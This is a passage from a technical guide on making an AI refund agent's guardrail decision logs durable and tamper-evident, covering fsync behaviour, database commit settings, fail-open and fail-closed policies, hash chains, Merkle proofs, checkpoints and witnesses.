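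Saltzer and colleagues drew a similar distinction for speech. In a live call, a network should pass on a slightly damaged packet rather than delay the conversation, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. With a recorded message, a short delay does little harm, and accuracy matters more because the listener can no longer ask the speaker to repeat anything. An auditor reading a decision record months later is in the same position as someone listening to a recording.

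Some data belongs in both groups. The retailer might send response times to a dashboard by fire-and-forget and also include them in the decision record, where an auditor can check whether the fraud judge timed out on a particular refund.

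## Writing the record before the decision takes effect

The delivery design described earlier saves each decision record on the guardrail's own disk, then sends it to the log store. If the refund goes out before the save finishes, a crash can leave a payment with no record, and retries can't help because there is no copy to send. The guardrail can avoid this by waiting to answer the refund request until the record is saved in a way that will survive a crash.

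### What "written" can mean

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and copies it to disk later, because disks are slow (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2021, *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*). A program that needs more certainty that its data is on disk calls fsync. This call forces the file's unwritten data to disk, tells the drive to empty its own cache, and only then returns.

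| Where the record is when the sender gets its answer | The program crashes | The operating system crashes or the power fails | The disk is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program memory | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Operating system's cache | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Flushed to one disk with fsync | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Memory of several machines | Usually survives if one machine fails | Lost if all fail together | Usually survives |
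| Flushed to disk on several machines | Survives | Survives | Survives if another copy remains |

In many programming languages, "flush" only moves data from the program's buffer to the operating system's cache, where a power failure still destroys it. For an audit, a record therefore counts as flushed only when fsync has succeeded. Shaw timed the steps for one decision event on a laptop. Appending it to a file took a median of 0.001 milliseconds, appending with a flush took 0.007, and adding fsync brought the total to 0.09.

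Even then, the guarantee depends on hardware and software below the program. A drive or a virtual machine can confirm a flush that it hasn't carried out. Arslan (2026) warns in *Janus* that Docker Desktop's virtual disk may have done this in some of his speed tests. A surprisingly fast flush is therefore a reason to check the device before relying on it.

### How PostgreSQL commits a record

PostgreSQL, the open-source database in Shaw's tests, uses a write-ahead log. Before it changes its tables on disk, it appends a description of each change to a separate file and flushes that file. It can delay updating the tables on disk until a checkpoint, when it flushes all changed data pages, according to PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration*. After a crash, it replays the write-ahead log to restore any changes missing from the tables. With the outbox described earlier, one flush therefore saves both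 the budget change and the decision record.

By default, PostgreSQL waits for this flush before it reports success. Under asynchronous commit, the setting that lost seven decisions in Shaw's tests, it reports success first and flushes shortly afterwards. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual, warns against this mode when the client will take external actions that rely on the database keeping the transaction. Paying a refund is such an action. Shaw puts the risk period at a few hundred milliseconds. At the peak rate, a period of 300 milliseconds exposes 15 decisions. The period may be longer on a busy machine, because the operating system isn't guaranteed to run the background writer on time.

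An asynchronous commit doesn't corrupt the database. According to the PostgreSQL manual, a crash leaves the database as if the lost transactions had been cleanly cancelled. This is why Shaw's chains still verified after the losses.

The setting that controls this, synchronous_commit, has five values. Postgres Pro's *Write Ahead Log* lists which crashes each one covers:

| Setting | What must finish before the client hears "success" |
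|---|---|
| off | No flush |
| local | Flush on the main server |
| remote_write | The same, and the standby server has passed the record to its operating system |
| on (default) | Flush on both servers |
| remote_apply | The same, and queries on the standby can see the change |

If nobody has named a synchronous standby, the four settings other than "off" all give the same protection, a flush on one server, according to the PostgreSQL manual. An operator who sees "on" may wrongly assume that a second machine has the record. A program can also change the setting for a single transaction. The retailer could use this to commit unimportant data quickly, but a developer could also switch off the flush for decision records while the setting in the server's configuration file is still "on". An auditor should therefore check the setting in the sessions that write the log.

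### When the flush itself fails

Retrying a failed fsync is dangerous on Linux. Rebello and colleagues built a tool that made a chosen disk write fail once, and used it to test three common file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs. After the failure, all three marked the affected data as already saved. A second fsync then had nothing left to write, so it succeeded even though the data had never reached the disk.

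PostgreSQL mishandled failed flushes for 20 years. When a flush failed during a checkpoint, it tried again, received a false report of success, and deleted the part of its write-ahead log that still held the data. It now stops instead and rebuilds its state from that log. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* records that developers also added this change to older versions, back to 9.4.

Redis, a widely used in-memory data store, didn't check whether fsync had succeeded before it reported success to its client. LMDB, an embedded database, sometimes reported a failure when the data on disk was correct. None of the five programs Rebello and colleagues tested handled every failure properly, though the tested versions are now at least five years old.

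Two of the findings matter for logs written directly to files. In one mode, ext4 sometimes reported a failure only at the next fsync, so a guardrail could acknowledge a lost record and receive the error only while writing the next one. On ext4 and XFS, the newest data stayed readable in memory after the failure, so a guardrail that reads each record back to check it may read a correct copy that disappears at the next restart. After a failed flush, the safe course is to stop acknowledging records, treat everything written since the last successful flush as doubtful, and recover from what is actually on disk.

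### Copies that nobody has flushed

Some systems rely on several machines instead of a flush to disk. The messaging system NATS JetStream keeps copies of each message on several servers and promises at-least-once delivery. Its documentation said that an acknowledged message had been "successfully persisted". *NATS 2.12.1* (Kingsbury, 2025), a report for the testing company Jepsen, found that by default the servers acknowledged messages immediately but called fsync only every two minutes.

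Kingsbury simulated power failures with a file system that discards unflushed data. In one run, the cluster lost 131,418 of 930,005 messages (14%), covering about 30 seconds of writes. In another, servers failed one at a time within the first two minutes, and NATS deleted the whole stream. At its peak rate, the refund agent makes 6,000 decisions in two minutes.

NATS engineers replied that most production systems put each server in a separate data centre zone, which makes simultaneous failures less likely. But a single operating system crash can be enough if other servers are slow. Suppose servers A, B and C each keep a copy, and a record counts as stored once two of them have it:

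1. A and B hold the record in memory, so the guardrail gets its acknowledgement.
2. B loses power and restarts without the record.
3. A pauses or loses its network connection.
4. B and C form a majority and continue as if the record had never existed.

Kingsbury produced this kind of loss by combining one simulated power failure with paused processes. Afterwards, servers permanently returned different sets of messages. In the same version, ordinary process crashes didn't cause losses, so a team that tests only by killing the process would miss the problem.

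NATS can flush every message to disk, which limits it to a few hundred messages a second, according to its documentation. That is enough for the refund agent, so the retailer would gain little by accepting the default, and the project has since documented the default's risk. But flushing doesn't protect messages from later damage. When Kingsbury corrupted single bits in data files on a minority of servers, one run lost 679,153 of 1,367,069 acknowledged messages. Synadia, the company behind NATS, replied that it was still working on recovery from such damage.

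A backup server also helps only if the sender waits for it to receive each record. Arslan's system copies its log to a second process. When he killed the first process during a stream of writes and switched to the copy, one acknowledged write in 40 was missing, and the log still passed verification.

### Why an early answer can't guarantee a record

All these losses follow the same pattern, which *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) turns into a short proof. Let *A* be the moment when the guardrail returns its decision and *S* the moment when the record reaches storage that survives the crash in question. If *A* comes before *S*, a crash can happen between them. After the restart, storage looks the same as if the request had never arrived, so no recovery program can restore the record. A system that answers before *S* therefore can't guarantee that every decision it has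 returned will have a record.

Beshane distinguishes *S* from an earlier moment *W*, when the operating system has the record in memory. If a guardrail answers between *W* and *S*, its records can survive a crash of its own process but not a power failure. Faster queues, background tasks and cryptographic signatures do not close this gap.

The proof shows what a system can't guarantee, but not how often it will lose records. The number of records at risk is roughly the decision rate multiplied by the delay between answer and flush. At 50 decisions a second, a delay of 4 milliseconds puts 0.2 records at risk on average. With a flush every two minutes, a crash destroys about 3,000 records on average. An operator might accept the first risk and reject the second, but should know which one applies to their system.

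Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, shows this in a signed receipt containing the request's identifier, a hash of the request, the record's position in the log and a field called "durable". In buffered mode, the prototype returns the receipt without waiting for the disk and sets "durable" to false. In its other two modes, it waits for a flush, either of the data alone or of the data and all the file's metadata, and sets the field to true. A client that keeps its receipt can later ask the operator to produce the matching record.

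The prototype also stops accepting requests if a write or a flush fails, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. When it restarts, it removes an incomplete final record, since nobody received a durable receipt for it, but it does not open a log with damage anywhere else.

### What waiting for the disk costs

Beshane measured the three modes on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes. Each figure is the median of 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests.

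| Mode | Median delay | 99th percentile | Requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check, no record | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Flush of data | 16.02 ms | 33.96 ms | 240 |
| Flush of data and metadata | 16.01 ms | 29.70 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. That could make a separate flush for each record too slow for a service that makes thousands of decisions a second. The refund agent peaks at 50 decisions a second, about a fifth of what the system can handle when it flushes each record.

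Its delay should also be well below 16 milliseconds, because most of that time came from queueing. Each worker sent a new request as soon as the previous one finished, and all of them needed the same lock. The median was about 4 milliseconds with one worker, 16 with four and 32 with eight, while the throughput hardly changed. One flush therefore takes about *s* = 4.1 milliseconds. If refund requests arrive at random and keep the disk busy for a share *ρ* = 50/243 ≈ 0.21 of the time, the average wait for earlier flushes is

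*ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)) ≈ 0.5 milliseconds.

That gives a total of about 4.6 milliseconds, assuming every flush takes equally long. Customers wouldn't notice this delay because the model calls take much longer. In Arslan's test of a lending agent, those calls took a median of 1.35 seconds per application in the first run.

These numbers come from a very simple system. Beshane's test used one fixed policy, one machine, no network and a single writer for all records. Flush time also varies widely between machines. Beshane's 4 milliseconds is more than 40 times Shaw's 0.09.

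Shaw's decision point, which stores its records in a database, had much less spare capacity. One customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9, so the log would sometimes have failed to keep up with the refund agent's peak. The disk was only a small part of the cause. Each new record held a lock for about 13 milliseconds, of which the flush to disk took about 2.5. Exchanging messages with the database and preparing the record took the rest. Shaw estimates that moving the database 3 milliseconds further away would roughly halve the limit. The refund agent would then be limited to about 40 records a second, which is below its peak. A builder should therefore measure the whole path, including the network.

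Group commit can raise the limit without acknowledging records before they are saved. During one flush, new records collect in memory, and the next flush saves them all together. If each flush takes 4 milliseconds and 1,000 records arrive every second, an average flush covers four records. PostgreSQL supports group commit, but in Shaw's system each transaction holds the lock until its own flush is complete, so no other record can join that flush. Shaw proposes releasing the lock once the record has its place in the chain and then waiting for a shared flush.

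Arslan's system uses group commit and reached 195,393 events a second from 256 senders, with 99% of events taking no more than about 3 milliseconds. This is one of the tests run on the doubtful virtual disk, so it is better evidence that batching helps than that durable writes are this fast.

Even a slow implementation can be tolerable for an agent. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a check for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that saves each decision before granting permission. The check added a median of 85 milliseconds to a tool call. Zhou tested it with storage errors but not with a loss of power.

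### When the record can't be written

Writing the record first means that a full disk or a broken database can stop refunds. When a write fails, the guardrail has to either block the refund (fail closed) or let it through without a record (fail open), and either choice can be right.

Failing closed ensures that no action goes ahead without a record. It also removes a thief's incentive to break the log, since that would stop the refunds too. But the log becomes one more component that can take the whole service down. An innocent mistake, such as letting the disk fill up, would leave every customer waiting, and an attacker who only wants to cause disruption could target the log. Staff under pressure might then switch off the guardrail, which would be worse than a gap in the log.

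Failing open protects a service that people need. If an agent arranges urgent medical transport, losing a record does less harm than failing to send an ambulance. PayPal's gateway and the agent recorder NovaFabric both prioritize the service over their usage records for similar reasons. But an attacker who can overload the log can then act without leaving a record. A temporary exception can also last a long time. Microsoft needed 17 days to introduce even a partial workaround for its log failure in 2024, and the refund agent would make 17 million decisions in that time.

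Speed is a weak argument for failing open. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, compared several versions of an agent's software under injected faults. In 100 trials with invalid or outdated permission, the fail-open version carried out every action, while the simplest fail-closed version blocked every one with no loss of throughput. Adding durable logging roughly halved throughput, and the complete system, with recovery and sealed evidence, ran at about a seventh of the fail-open speed. The faults involved permissions rather than a failed log, but refusing an action is equally quick in both cases.

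The choice also depends on which part has failed. If only the log is down, the guardrail can still apply its rules. But when Shaw's decision point can't save the record, it returns an error instead of a decision, so a client that fails open proceeds without the check as well as the record. Receipts like Beshane's suggest an alternative, in which the guardrail could return "allow" with "durable" set to false and let the client decide whether that is good enough for the action.

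### A separate rule for each kind of action

A retailer doesn't need one answer for everything. It can choose according to whether the action can wait, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much harm it could do without a record. For the refund agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | When the record can't be written | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order's status | Proceed with a gap marker | It changes nothing, and the customer is waiting |
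| Refund of up to 50 dollars | Proceed with a gap marker, at most 200 times a day | The total at risk is 10,000 dollars |
| Refund above 50 dollars | Hold until the log works | A refund can usually wait an hour |
| Change the account that receives refunds | Refuse | It is valuable to a thief and hard to reverse |
| Freeze an account after suspected fraud | Proceed with a gap marker | Waiting helps the thief |

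The last row shows that "closed" isn't always the cautious setting, because an emergency stop that needs a working log could fail during the incident it was built for.

Shaw's system sets the rule by role, meaning the identity under which an agent acts. A role is either "closed" or "open with alert", and it can be stricter than the organisation's default but never looser. That default is initially "open with alert", so if an operator turns on enforcement and changes nothing else, the guardrail stops blocking forbidden actions whenever the decision point is down.

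Under "open with alert", the client library writes a gap marker to a file on its own machine, flushes it, and only then runs the action. It sends the marker to the central log later. The order matters as much as it does for decision records, because a marker still in memory would be lost in the same crash as the evidence it was supposed to replace. The file also needs to be independent of whatever has failed. If the log's disk is full, for example, the file needs to be on a different disk.

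A useful gap marker contains:

- the operation identifier, so that a reviewer can find the payment
- the exact action and its arguments, or a commitment to them
- the time and the error that prevented a normal record
- whether the guardrail had checked the action, and with what result
- the rule that let the action proceed, and its version

For a longer outage, the client can add a marker for the whole period, with its start, end and number of actions. The count lets a reviewer notice if individual markers are missing. If the client can't save a marker either, it should refuse the action, except in the few cases where refusing is dangerous. The client also has to keep the counter for the daily limit on its own disk, since a restart would otherwise reset the counter to zero.

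A log that hangs is harder to handle than one that returns an error. If the database freezes, nothing may be running to enforce its own time limits, so the client needs a separate deadline, which is two seconds in Shaw's library. A decision may still reach the log after the client has given up. In Shaw's tests, 65 calls had both a decision record and a gap marker. Both were accurate, but a reviewer who added up checked and unchecked actions would count those calls twice. Shaw suggests linking the marker to the abandoned decision. The client could also send its deadline with the request, so that the decision point doesn't record a decision after the deadline has passed.

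### Recording the intent and the outcome

Suppose the guardrail allows the 620-dollar refund, flushes the record and releases the call, and then the agent's software crashes. The log proves that the guardrail allowed the refund, but not that the money was sent.

The agent needs to write an intent record before the action and an outcome record after it, both with the same operation identifier. A single record written before a payment can't include the result, and if the software waits until after the payment, a crash between the payment and the write leaves no record of it. The guardrail's "allow" entry can serve as the intent record if it contains the exact call.

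| When the crash happens | In the log | Has the money moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is durable | Nothing | No |
| After the intent record, before the payment | Intent | No |
| After the payment, before the outcome record is durable | Intent | Yes |
| After the outcome record is durable | Intent and outcome | Yes |

The second and third rows look the same in the log. More careful logging can't separate them, because no single write covers both the log and the payment system. Two records still give investigators a complete list of the refunds they need to check. If a payment takes 400 milliseconds, about 20 refunds are under way at any moment during the peak (50 per second × 0.4 seconds), so a crash then leaves about 20 refunds to check.

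Xu tested this with an agent that changed records in a separate small database. The complete version saved an intent before each action, marked it as in progress, and added the outcome afterwards. After a crash, it queried the database to find out what had happened. When Xu removed the intent and outcome records, all 170 relevant changes were orphaned, meaning that they had taken effect but the agent's log had no final entry for them. When Xu kept the records but removed the database query, the system never repeated an action, but all 100 known crashes after a change stayed unresolved because the system could not determine whether the change had taken effect.

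The complete version resolved all of its planned recovery cases, but it refused to mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 trials with faults in saving that evidence remained open. Refusing to continue, or failing closed, prevents an unrecorded action before a payment, but once the money has gone it only leaves the case open. The software should then keep the result, try again to save it, and alert someone if it can't. Xu's tests used 24 invented cases and a database built for the experiment, so real payment services may be harder to query.

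For the refund agent, recovery could work as follows:

1. After a restart, list every intent that has no outcome.
2. Ask the payment system about each operation identifier.
3. If the payment went through, add an outcome record that says so and names the payment system as its source.
4. If the payment system has definitely rejected or cancelled it, record that instead.
5. If the answer is unclear, record "unknown" and pass the case to a person.

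When the payment system returns "not found", the payment request may still be on its way. If the agent records "not paid" at once, the log may be wrong a second later. The agent can instead wait until the payment system would no longer accept the original request, or cancel the operation explicitly. It can also send the same request again, but only if the payment system recognises repeated identifiers.

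Arslan's system holds an action until its record is durable and gives each action an identifier for detecting repeats. But one of its connections to outside tools doesn't pass the identifier on, so a tool that crashes while handling a call may receive the call twice.

The intent record needs stronger protection than the outcome record. It has to be durable before the payment, since no other system can show that the guardrail gave permission. If a crash destroys an outcome record, the retailer can usually get the result from the payment system. It can therefore save outcomes in groups, or with asynchronous commit, and look up a few more results after a crash. This also helps with capacity, because intents and outcomes together reach almost 100 records a second at the peak, while a single log in Shaw's tests accepted about 77.

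## Making changes and deletions detectable

People can still tamper with a record that survives a power failure. An employee who profits from a fraudulent refund and can write to the log database might change "deny" to "allow", delete the record or cut off the end of the log. Cryptography lets an auditor detect these changes but doesn't prevent them. Detection requires the auditor to hold something that the employee couldn't alter.

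### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256). The same record always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who noted a record's hash in December can therefore tell in March whether the record has changed.

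Hashing needs no secret, so an employee who edits a record can also compute the new hash and store it in place of the old one. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, which is kept secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The auditor must get the public key from a source other than the log, since a forger could supply a false log together with a matching key. Beshane's verification program never accepts a key merely because it arrived with the signature.

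A valid signature shows who signed a statement, but the statement may still be wrong. Zhou signed receipts in which one field contradicted the corresponding log entry. The verification program accepted five kinds of contradiction, including a wrong decision and a wrong tool name, because it never compared those fields with the entry. It rejected all five once Zhou added the comparisons.

### A chain of four refunds

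A hash chain links each record to everything before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

where H is the hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. To follow this by hand, replace SHA-256 with a toy function: multiply the previous value by 7, add the refund in dollars and keep the last three digits. It offers no security, but it links records in the same way. Starting from 0, four refunds give this chain:

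| Record | Refund | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 dollars | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | 620 dollars | 7 × 40 + 620 = 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 15 dollars | 7 × 900 + 15 = 6,315 | 315 |
| 4 | 450 dollars | 7 × 315 + 450 = 2,655 | 655 |

An auditor checks the chain by recalculating every value.

| What the employee does | What the auditor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes record 2 to 120 dollars | 400 at record 2, where the log has 900 | Fails |
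| Also stores 400 with record 2 | 815 at record 3, where the log has 315 | Fails |
| Removes record 2 | 295 at record 3, where the log has 315 | Fails |
| Cuts off records 3 and 4 | 040 and 900, as stored | Passes |
| Changes record 2 and replaces every later value | 040, 400, 815 and 155, as stored | Passes |

Cutting off the end of a log, known as truncation, passes verification for the same reason that Shaw's chains still verified after a crash removed their last records. Replacing all the later values also passes, and a computer can do it for a million records in seconds. But an auditor who had already noted the last value, 655, would catch both, because the truncated chain ends in 900 and the rebuilt one in 155.

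In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last event because no later event depended on it. The test overstates the protection the chain provides, because it left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would have gone undetected at all ten positions.

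### Keys that change after every record

In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey published an influential method for protecting logs on a machine that an intruder might eventually take over. The machine stores each record with a tag, a short value computed from the record and a secret key. It then derives the next key from the current one with a one-way function and erases the current one. An intruder who seizes the machine at 14:05 finds only the 14:05 key and can't derive earlier keys from it, so any change to the records from 14:00 will leave a wrong tag. A trusted machine that holds the first key can recompute all the later keys and check the tags. The intruder can still write false records from 14:05 onwards, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept for their own system.

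A decade later, Ma and Tsudik pointed out that separate tags don't protect the end of the log from deletion. If the intruder deletes the last 20 records along with their tags, every remaining tag is still correct. They proposed merging each new tag into a single running tag for the whole log and erasing the previous value. A shortened log then doesn't match the running tag, and the intruder can't compute the older value that would match it.

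*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a current version that records programs' requests to the Linux operating system. Nitro periodically saves its running tag so that an auditor who finds tampering can tell which earlier records are intact. If a saved tag were unencrypted, an intruder could truncate the log to the point where it was saved and present that tag as the latest one, as was possible with an earlier system, KennyLoggings. To prevent this, Nitro encrypts each saved tag with a value derived from a secret that it then overwrites.

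In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its log data, while an older tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98%. Even a 2.2% loss would mean losing the records of 22,000 of the refund agent's decisions a day, though the agent's load is far lighter than the load in those tests.

These schemes suit a retailer that checks its own servers. They are less useful for convincing a court, because an auditor who holds the first key could also have forged the tags.

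### Proving that one record is in the log

To check one refund against the last value of a hash chain, an auditor needs all the later records, or at least their hashes. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For eight records, the software hashes each record to get L1 to L8, then hashes neighbouring pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left:

```
                 Root
             /          \
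         N1-4            N5-8
        /    \          /    \
     N1-2    N3-4    N5-6    N7-8
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4  L5  L6  L7  L8
```

Suppose a customer disputes refund 3 and the auditor already has a trustworthy copy of the root. The operator supplies record 3 and three hashes: L4, N1-2 and N5-8. The auditor then calculates:

1. L3 from the record
2. N3-4 = H(L3 ‖ L4)
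3. N1-4 = H(N1-2 ‖ N3-4)
4. Root = H(N1-4 ‖ N5-8)

If the result matches the trusted root, record 3 is in the log unchanged. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,000,000 records (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) applied such trees to logs whose operator might be dishonest. For a log of 80 million events, its prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof, where a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, 35 times the refund agent's peak.

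The retailer's own auditor may not need the hash tree, since a computer can rehash a day's 2 gigabytes of decision fields in seconds. The tree is more useful for a customer or regulator who should see one refund but not a million others.

Software should mark records and inner nodes of the tree differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a record. The operator's signature should also cover the number of records, because some programs, including those by Beshane and by Bindschaedler and colleagues, fill an incomplete tree by repeating the last hash. Three records then have the same root as four records whose last two are identical. Beshane's signed statements include the count, which removes the ambiguity.

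### Proving that the log has only grown

An auditor who saved the root when the log had six records will also want to know whether those six are still there, unchanged, now that it has eight. A consistency proof answers this without the records themselves. In the tree above, it consists of N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The auditor uses them to calculate both roots:

- old root = H(N1-4 ‖ N5-6)
- new root = H(N1-4 ‖ H(N5-6 ‖ N7-8))

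If both match, the new log begins with the same six records. If the operator had edited record 5, N5-6 would have changed, and no single value of N5-6 could produce both the old root and the new one. For a log of 1,000,000 records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### How often to take a checkpoint

All these checks depend on a root that the operator can't replace unnoticed. A checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's root, length and time, provides this protection once someone outside the operator's control has a copy.

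Zhou shortened a 600-entry chain, once to 550 entries and once to 350. Both versions passed the log's own verification. An auditor with a checkpoint from entry 400 detected the cut to 350, because the checkpoint covered more entries than remained, but had no evidence of the cut to 550.

The records added since the last checkpoint are therefore exposed, meaning that someone who controls the log can rewrite or remove them without contradicting it. If the retailer makes *r* decisions a second, takes a checkpoint every *T* seconds and needs *d* seconds to deliver it, up to *r*(*T* + *d*) records are exposed. With immediate delivery, the refund agent's figures are:

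| Time between checkpoints | Exposed at the average rate | Exposed at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 694 | 3,000 |
| One hour | 41,667 | 180,000 |

With hourly checkpoints, a ten-minute flood of 30,000 fraudulent requests could start and end between two checkpoints. With one-minute checkpoints, a 30-second delivery delay would raise the number of requests not yet covered by a checkpoint at the peak from 3,000 to 4,500.

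Frequent checkpoints take little storage. Zhou's are at most 192 bytes each, so one a minute adds less than 280 kilobytes a day. However, his tool re-verifies the whole chain at each checkpoint, which took 1.1 seconds for 50,000 entries and would take about 20 seconds for a million. Beshane's prototype avoids this by building a separate tree for each batch of records and linking the signed roots. It took 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records, so the 3,000 records from a peak minute should take about 3 milliseconds.

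The outside party should raise an alarm when a checkpoint doesn't arrive. Otherwise a dishonest operator can stop sending checkpoints, rewrite the records not yet covered by one, and blame the network.

### Certificate Transparency and logs with two versions

The best-known use of these proofs protects websites. A browser trusts a site because a certification authority has issued it a certificate, but an authority can issue one to an impostor by mistake or because of an attack. In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed public Merkle-tree logs of all certificates, where site owners can look for ones they never requested. Browsers would reject any certificate without a log operator's signed promise to include it.

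The log operator makes this promise immediately but has a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, to add the certificate to the tree. Anyone who holds the promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the operator. A vendor of guardrails could give its customers similar promises. With a merge delay of one hour, up to 180,000 of the refund agent's decisions could be promised but not yet in the tree, so the vendor would still have to save each record durably before answering. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets no upper limit on the delay. It requires an operator with no new entries to sign the unchanged root again with a new timestamp, so the operator can't blame a missing checkpoint on a lack of entries.

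Consistency proofs do not prevent a company from showing different versions of its log to different readers. Suppose record 7 shows a 620-dollar refund as denied in the version the retailer gives the regulator, but as allowed in the version it gives its own accountants. Both versions start with the same six records and keep growing. Each has correct hashes, valid signatures and sound consistency proofs, so neither the regulator nor the accountants can discover the deception alone.

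The 2013 document stated that readers could detect this problem efficiently by comparing roots. Version 2.0 is more cautious and advises readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a misbehaving log can evade the audit by giving clients inconsistent views. It leaves the remedy to other work.

Readers can easily compare checkpoints once they have each other's. Two signed checkpoints with the same length and different roots prove that the operator kept two logs. If the lengths differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to produce if the logs conflict. Ensuring that readers get each other's checkpoints is harder. Crosby and Wallach require clients to send each new checkpoint to the auditors immediately, and auditors to exchange the checkpoints they receive. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

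Independent organisations called witnesses make this checking routine. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If readers accept a checkpoint only when *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it, an operator with two conflicting versions of the log needs at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses to sign both, because any two groups of *k* share at least that many members. One corrupt witness is therefore enough when two of three must sign, but the operator needs two when three of four must sign. Witnesses don't read the decisions, so they can't tell whether a record is true or whether the guardrail failed to write one.

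### Cloud digests and public blockchains

Some cloud providers include part of this protection. AWS's CloudTrail service records actions in a customer's cloud account, such as changes to database settings. If the customer turns on its integrity feature, AWS delivers a signed digest every hour that contains the hashes of that hour's log files and a link to the previous digest. The retailer can then detect whether an employee has edited those files. The feature doesn't cover the guardrail's own decision records. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, the retailer must also trust AWS, which is a problem if AWS is a party to the dispute.

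The paper's own system, the Agent Flight Recorder, publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The system detected all ten attempts to create a second version of the log when it published the roots, and none when it didn't. The paper's summary gives the overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but in its measurements those figures are totals. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes.

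At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing a root cost about 0.2 cents on a secondary network and 6.89 dollars on the main Ethereum network. Publishing one root a minute for the refund agent would cost about 3.30 dollars a day on the secondary network and 9,900 dollars a day on the main one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain spares the parties from agreeing on a trusted intermediary in advance. This is true of the ledger, but the parties still need to know which of its entries belong to the retailer, and they need the records themselves, which are stored elsewhere. The paper didn't test the blockchain against simpler alternatives such as a timestamping service, and it advises that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A retailer and a regulator who can agree on two or three witnesses have little reason to pay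 for a blockchain.

### Which measure works against whom

| Threat | Useful measures | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder who takes over a guardrail server | Keys that change after every record; copies sent to another machine | Write false new records |
| Rogue administrator of the log database | Signing key outside the administrator's reach; checkpoints held elsewhere | Alter records newer than the last checkpoint |
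| Dishonest operator who controls the database and the key | Independent witnesses; auditors who compare checkpoints | Write false records from the start, or none |
| Thief with a copy of the signing key | Checkpoints that witnesses signed before the theft; a new key | Sign false checkpoints until someone notices |

The retailer should keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. A team that doesn't run the log database should control the module. Because the module will sign whatever an authorised program submits, a small signing service in front of it can refuse any checkpoint that covers fewer entries than the last one or lacks a valid consistency proof. A rogue database administrator would then need the other team's help to replace an old checkpoint.

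Once a thief has the signing key, a signature alone doesn't show whether the retailer or the thief made it. Auditors can then rely only on checkpoints that a witness received before the theft. The retailer may not know when the theft happened, just as Microsoft didn't know when its signing key was stolen. Replacing the key every few months limits the period in doubt. Certificate Transparency has a procedure for closing a log that also works here. The operator publishes a final checkpoint and can then destroy the private key, so nobody can steal it later.

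### Write-once storage

A hash can reveal that a record was changed but can't restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original by preventing anyone from changing or deleting it before a set date. It complements Nitro's method because the server can sign each record immediately and copy it to write-once storage a moment later. An intruder can then destroy only the records that haven't been copied yet.

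Its protection depends on the device or provider working as promised, as Crosby and Wallach observe of write-only appliances. It also depends on the settings. AWS's version, Object Lock, has a governance mode, in which users with a special permission can delete records early, and a compliance mode, in which no user can. Even in compliance mode, a customer can destroy the records by closing the account. The retailer could guard against its own managers by keeping a second copy in an account that its auditor controls.

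Customers' conversations should stay out of write-once storage, because the retailer may have to erase them.

When the retention period ends, the retailer has to delete old records without letting an insider remove newer ones. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree for this too, by attaching a summary of the records' attributes to each inner node. If each node stored the latest expiry date among the records below it, the retailer could delete a whole branch after that date and keep only the branch's hash and summary. An auditor could then verify that every deleted record had expired, without seeing any of them.

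## Finding records that were never written

Checkpoints, signatures and write-once storage protect a record only after it has entered the log. If the guardrail approves a refund without creating a record, all of these checks still pass.

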